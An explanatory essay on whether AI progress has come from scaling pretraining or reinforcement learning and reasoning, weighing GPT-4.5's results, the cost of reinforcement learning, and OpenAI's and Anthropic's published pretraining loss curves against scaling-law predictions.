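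The result was a much larger advance than the employees had described in Orion. METR, which evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In a comparison by Epoch AI, GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, and GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's. Scores on well-known benchmarks also rose sharply in both cases, although Epoch AI chose benchmarks on which the earlier model had struggled.

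Epoch AI expected the advantage of scaling post-training instead of pretraining to be temporary. By one estimate, labs could multiply post-training compute by ten every four months. If post-training started at 1% of the pretraining budget, it would match that budget after eight months, and each further increase after that would be expensive. Epoch AI expected this pace to be unsustainable for much more than a year, and predicted that OpenAI would return to larger training runs with GPT-6.

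### Objections about cost

Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* gives a more pessimistic account of the same economics. He compared the two halves of OpenAI's o1 chart and found that the line for reinforcement learning was half as steep as the line for test-time compute. On a logarithmic axis, that is a large difference. If tenfold more test-time compute adds 30 points and tenfold more reinforcement learning adds 15, a rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times the test-time compute or 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. If training initially cost Epoch AI's illustrative $2 million, a 10,000-fold increase would bring it to $20 billion.

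The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* presents Ord's explanation of why reinforcement learning needs so much computation. In pretraining, each token can give the model up to about 16 bits of information, the amount needed to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. In reinforcement learning, a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit, and only after a whole chain of reasoning. Over 10,000 tokens, the model can therefore get up to about 160,000 bits from pretraining but only one from a pass-or-fail grade. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a trained model can already predict much of the text it reads, and knowing whether a proof works is probably worth more than knowing which synonym an author preferred. Even so, it helps explain the amount of computation required.

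Ord also argues, in *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, that longer chains of reasoning contributed more than better training did. Ho and Berg, whose data he reused, had attributed about half the gain to each. The split matters because a lab pays for training once, but a longer chain adds to the cost of every answer. Suppose a tenfold larger pretraining run costs an extra $1.8 billion, and raising the cost of each answer from one cent to ten gives the same improvement. Reasoning is then cheaper for the first 20 billion answers and more expensive after that. Longer reasoning makes the most sense for hard questions with valuable answers.

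OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4 mini* reports that reinforcement learning still follows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, even after another tenfold increase in both training compute and reasoning. This answers the fear that the method would soon stop working, but not Ord's complaint about cost, since he describes the same straight line on a logarithmic axis.

Another reply is that the slope may not be fixed. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesized in December 2026 that models differ in how well they use extra tokens, and that getting better at this could raise benchmark scores while pretraining loss barely moves. If they're right, Ord's slopes from 2024 overstate how much test-time compute later models needed for the same gain.

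So far, progress has not slowed in the way these costs might suggest. On the September 2026 ECI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, again about 15 points a year. But OpenAI's pretraining was improving quickly by then, which could have made up for weaker returns from reasoning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to separate the two in November 2026 using models with public weights, whose loss anyone can measure. He ran the base models of 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 on text and code newer than their training data, then fitted a formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its pretraining loss and release date. With loss held constant, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group improved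 by 13.3 points a year, so about 52% of their pace (interval 35% to 75%) did not depend on lower loss.

All 19 were already reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the one-off jump from models like GPT-4o to models like o1. It also includes every improvement that leaves loss unchanged, not only longer reasoning. Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading closed models, or would hold if labs could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into what comes after it. For open-weight models, though, roughly half of recent progress still coincided with better pretraining, so reasoning had added to pretraining without replacing it.

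## Whether larger pretraining had stopped paying

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Two weeks earlier, Altman had written on X that the company called the model Orion internally and that it would be OpenAI's last without chain-of-thought reasoning. On release day he warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Because GPT-4.5 was larger than GPT-4o but not a reasoning model, it is the clearest public evidence of how much a bigger pretraining run improved a model at the time.

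### GPT-4.5 as half a step

In the GPT-4.5 system card, OpenAI (2025) called the model its largest and most knowledgeable yet, but "not a frontier model". Knowledge had improved most. On PersonQA, a test of publicly known facts about people, GPT-4.5 got 78% right, against 28% for GPT-4o and 55% for o1. Coding improved much less. GPT-4.5 solved 38% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, which was 2 to 7 points better than GPT-4o and 30 points worse than deep research, OpenAI's reasoning-based research agent. METR tested an early version and estimated its time horizon at around 30 minutes. These results fit fairly well with what the employee had told The Information, that Orion was stronger at language than at code.

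It was also expensive. OpenAI charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 15 and 10 times its prices for the ChatGPT version of GPT-4o.

How disappointing this was depends on how much improvement people should have expected. In a conversation about the project that OpenAI later published, staff said they treated each whole GPT number as a hundredfold increase in compute. Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect, said GPT-4.5 had aimed for a tenfold jump. Two tenfold jumps make a hundredfold one, so GPT-4.5 was half a step, which fits its name.

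With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of about 0.05, the scaling law makes these predictions for the reducible loss (the gap between a model's loss and the floor E):

- ten times the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, a cut of 11%
- a hundred times the compute multiplies it by 100^(−0.05) ≈ 0.79, a cut of 21%

If GPT-3's reducible loss was 100, a hundredfold increase in compute would lower it to about 79 for GPT-4, and a further tenfold increase would lower it to about 71 for GPT-4.5. The drops are 21 points and about 9, so GPT-4.5's improvement should have been about 40% as large as GPT-4's. These numbers are only illustrative, because the exponent for OpenAI's recent models isn't public. But a model exactly on the curve could have struck OpenAI's employees as a "far smaller" improvement.

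Benchmark scores suggest that GPT-4.5 was roughly on trend. On Epoch AI's index, InstructGPT, a post-trained version of GPT-3, scores 104.6, GPT-4 scores 125.8 and GPT-4.5 scores 137.2. GPT-4.5's gain of 11.4 points was a little over half of GPT-4's 21.2, which is about right for half a generation. It was also larger than the 7-point gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the comparison Bloomberg's sources had used. The scores are imprecise, though, and InstructGPT's confidence interval runs from 80 to 112.

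The argument that GPT-4.5 fell short is that researchers had found better training methods in the two years since GPT-4, so GPT-4.5 should have benefited from those as well as from its size. According to its system card, GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's "computational efficiency" by more than ten times. That may be a loose way of describing a tenfold increase in compute. Read literally, it means that each operation achieved more. Combined with ten times the compute, this would make GPT-4.5 equivalent to a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, which its scores don't support.

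Whatever the scaling law predicted, customers had little reason to pay for GPT-4.5. GPT-4o was far cheaper, and its November 2024 version already scored 129.8. Less than seven weeks after GPT-4.5's release, OpenAI matched GPT-4.5's score with GPT-4.1, another model without reasoning.

### OpenAI's loss figures

Pretraining loss does not include the effects of later training. OpenAI kept its figures secret until 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argued that developers should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood.

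OpenAI tested 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of code from its own codebase. The staff who discussed GPT-4.5 had said this test was useful because the code isn't on the internet, so a model can't score well by memorising it.

The rounded figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the more precise ones come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The entries for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from Mowshowitz's reading of OpenAI's graph. The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct next token.

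| Base model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Average probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 | close to GPT-4 | about 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | close to GPT-4.5 | about 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Loss fell by 0.034 from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, less than half the fall of about 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Whether this was worse than the scaling law predicts depends on the floor E, which is unknown for this test. If the floor is zero, loss fell by about 4%, from 0.91 to 0.876, which is roughly what an exponent of 0.05 predicts for only twice the compute. If the floor is 0.60, the reducible loss fell by 11%, from 0.31 to 0.276, which is what the same exponent predicts for ten times the compute. A floor that high is possible, since OpenAI's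 best model is still at 0.732. The figures therefore don't show whether GPT-4.5 fell short of the law, but they do show that its pretraining was better than that of GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

They also allow a rough check on whether loss kept falling but became less useful. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, loss fell by about 0.08 and the score on Epoch AI's index rose by 7 points. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, loss fell by only 0.028 and the score rose by 7 to 9 points, depending on the version of GPT-4o. OpenAI says it post-trained these last two models in similar ways, though it added some new techniques for GPT-4.5. On this evidence, a given fall in loss still brought at least as large a gain as before.

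Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, though ifeng.com gives METR's range for that multiple as roughly four to ten. The first line also makes progress in the early years look steadier than it was. It implies a fall of less than 0.09 over four years, and the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone accounts for about 0.08.

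Mowshowitz saw a nearly flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, with improvement resuming at GPT-5.3. The one exception in that stretch was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's main line of models didn't match until GPT-5.5.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) drew a more optimistic conclusion from the same graph. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, he took it as confirmation from a closed lab of what he had been saying for a year, that pretraining was still improving but was too boring to get much attention. His claim is right about 2026 and about GPT-4.5, but it is harder to reconcile with the other models that OpenAI released between 2023 and 2025.

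### What could distort the curve

The flat stretch may be partly due to a change in how the models divide text into tokens. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to divide the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict. If it produced 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on the old scale, a real improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. The change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but not between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 unless the tokenizer changed again.

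A lab that puts more code into its training data will probably lower its loss on code, even if the model gets no better at predicting other text. Raschka mentions the proportion of code as one of the unglamorous choices that improve pretraining. Some of the fall in loss in 2026 may therefore come from training on a higher proportion of code. If Orion lacked enough coding data, as Bloomberg's sources said, a test on code would also understate the benefit of its extra size.

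Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph was an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible, and OpenAI admits that its sample of held-out code is small. A small sample could easily distort the gap of 0.002 between o1 and o3. It is much less likely to produce a fall of about 0.14 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, since OpenAI gave every model the same text.

The most serious omission is training compute. OpenAI plotted loss against time, and Raschka wants to see it plotted against compute. Without compute figures, a flat line could mean either that larger runs no longer helped or that OpenAI had not increased the size of its runs.

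### Why OpenAI's loss stayed flat

The pessimistic explanation is that larger pretraining runs had become a poor investment. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 and 2025 so far* argued in 2025 that returns from pretraining appeared weaker than they had been historically. It noted that GPT-5 probably didn't have a much better base model than its predecessors, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI agreed. GPT-4.5's price supports the argument, because a lab that had just built a model too expensive for most customers would reasonably hesitate to build a larger one.

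But a choice not to scale up is weak evidence that scaling up would have failed. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than even GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later, so OpenAI had a better base model but put cheaper ones into its products. GPT-5's smaller training run suggests that post-training offered more improvement for the money.

OpenAI may also have had trouble with its training runs. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that it was common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model codenamed Spud as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break in METR's graph. According to gw, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied its accumulated improvements, and then used computing power it had previously been unable to exploit. Outside estimates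 are that the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time for another in the five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra.

gw doesn't claim certainty and offers this as the default explanation that any other must beat. It fits the timing well, though it relies on public remarks and guesses about which models share a base. It also fits GPT-4.5 better than a general failure of returns does. Tootoonchian said that no single cluster had enough compute for GPT-4.5, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several, and that its older software could barely have coped.

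Google's progress suggests that returns from larger pretraining had not failed everywhere. It released Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and Oriol Vinyals, a leader of the Gemini project, wrote on X that better pretraining had contributed a drastic jump and that there were "no walls in sight". Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on Epoch AI's index, nearly 8 points more than Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored in June and 2 more than GPT-5.2 scored in December. But Vinyals also credited post-training, and Google gave no loss figures, so outsiders have only his word for how much pretraining contributed.

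Anthropic's figures are better evidence. Kaplan published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026 in reply to Pachocki. As oaoage explains, each lab used its own code, so only the slopes are comparable. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic's loss fell 11%, from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, over much the same period. Some of Anthropic's improvement was probably catching up with a stronger competitor.

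Anthropic did slow down at about the time of the reports on Orion. Its loss fell by roughly 0.012 from mid-2024 to mid-2025, less than half the earlier pace. It then reached 0.250 by April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, and 0.225 in November with an unreleased model. From April to November, the loss fell at a rate of about 0.043 a year, which is faster than before but far less than the sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's data. That difference fits gw's account of a backlog specific to OpenAI. Both curves also steepened in 2026 on different code, which makes a pure measurement artifact less likely.

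Pretraining could still improve, but size may not have been the main reason it did. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each used less than 10²⁶ operations in training, in many cases far less. Kaplan explained that algorithms had improved so quickly that a model's loss was now a much better guide to its abilities than its total training compute. Pachocki also attributes OpenAI's progress to new methods, and thinks a similar "avalanche of fundamental pretraining advancements" could come as early as 2027. Neither lab has published a comparison of large and small runs that used the same method, which would be needed to measure how much size helps.

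### Better data from the same internet

GPT-4.5 gave some support to the argument that text was running out. In OpenAI's conversation about the project, staff said compute had mostly limited research up to GPT-4, but from GPT-4.5 on, some kinds of data were the limit. They expected many small gains, perhaps 10% or 20% each, in how much a model learns from the same data, and saw no reason to predict that progress would stop.

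Later work shows how much such gains can add up to. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) asked how much of the progress from 2019 to 2025 came from better data and how much from better models. (Patel is the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.) For each year they took a representative public dataset and a representative open recipe for building and training a model, then trained small models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data. They couldn't fairly compare losses across different training data, so they compared average scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice.

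With a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, the newer data was equivalent to a 12.0-fold increase in compute and the newer recipes to a 3.7-fold increase. The two improvements were largely independent, and together they would be equivalent to about a 44-fold increase. The 2019 dataset consisted of about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025, public datasets drew on the whole web and used trained classifiers to select the pages that helped models most.

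This complicates Sutskever's remark that there is only one internet. Researchers got much more out of that internet by collecting more of it and selecting better text from it, an improvement that a count of the remaining tokens doesn't measure. But selection has limits, as Patel and Han acknowledge, because a stricter filter leaves less text. A large model then has to be trained on the same pages dozens of times, which can be worse than training it once on a larger, messier collection.

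The experiment also used only 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than the 10²⁶ McCandlish mentioned. Small models have little capacity to waste on bad text, so Patel and Han expect careful text selection to matter less at the frontier. They also think their measure undervalues better recipes, because much of the work on models went into making very large training runs possible.

They did not test synthetic data, which labs use widely. They warn that the main source of pretraining progress will stall if synthetic data can't substitute for new human text, although they have no particular reason to expect that.
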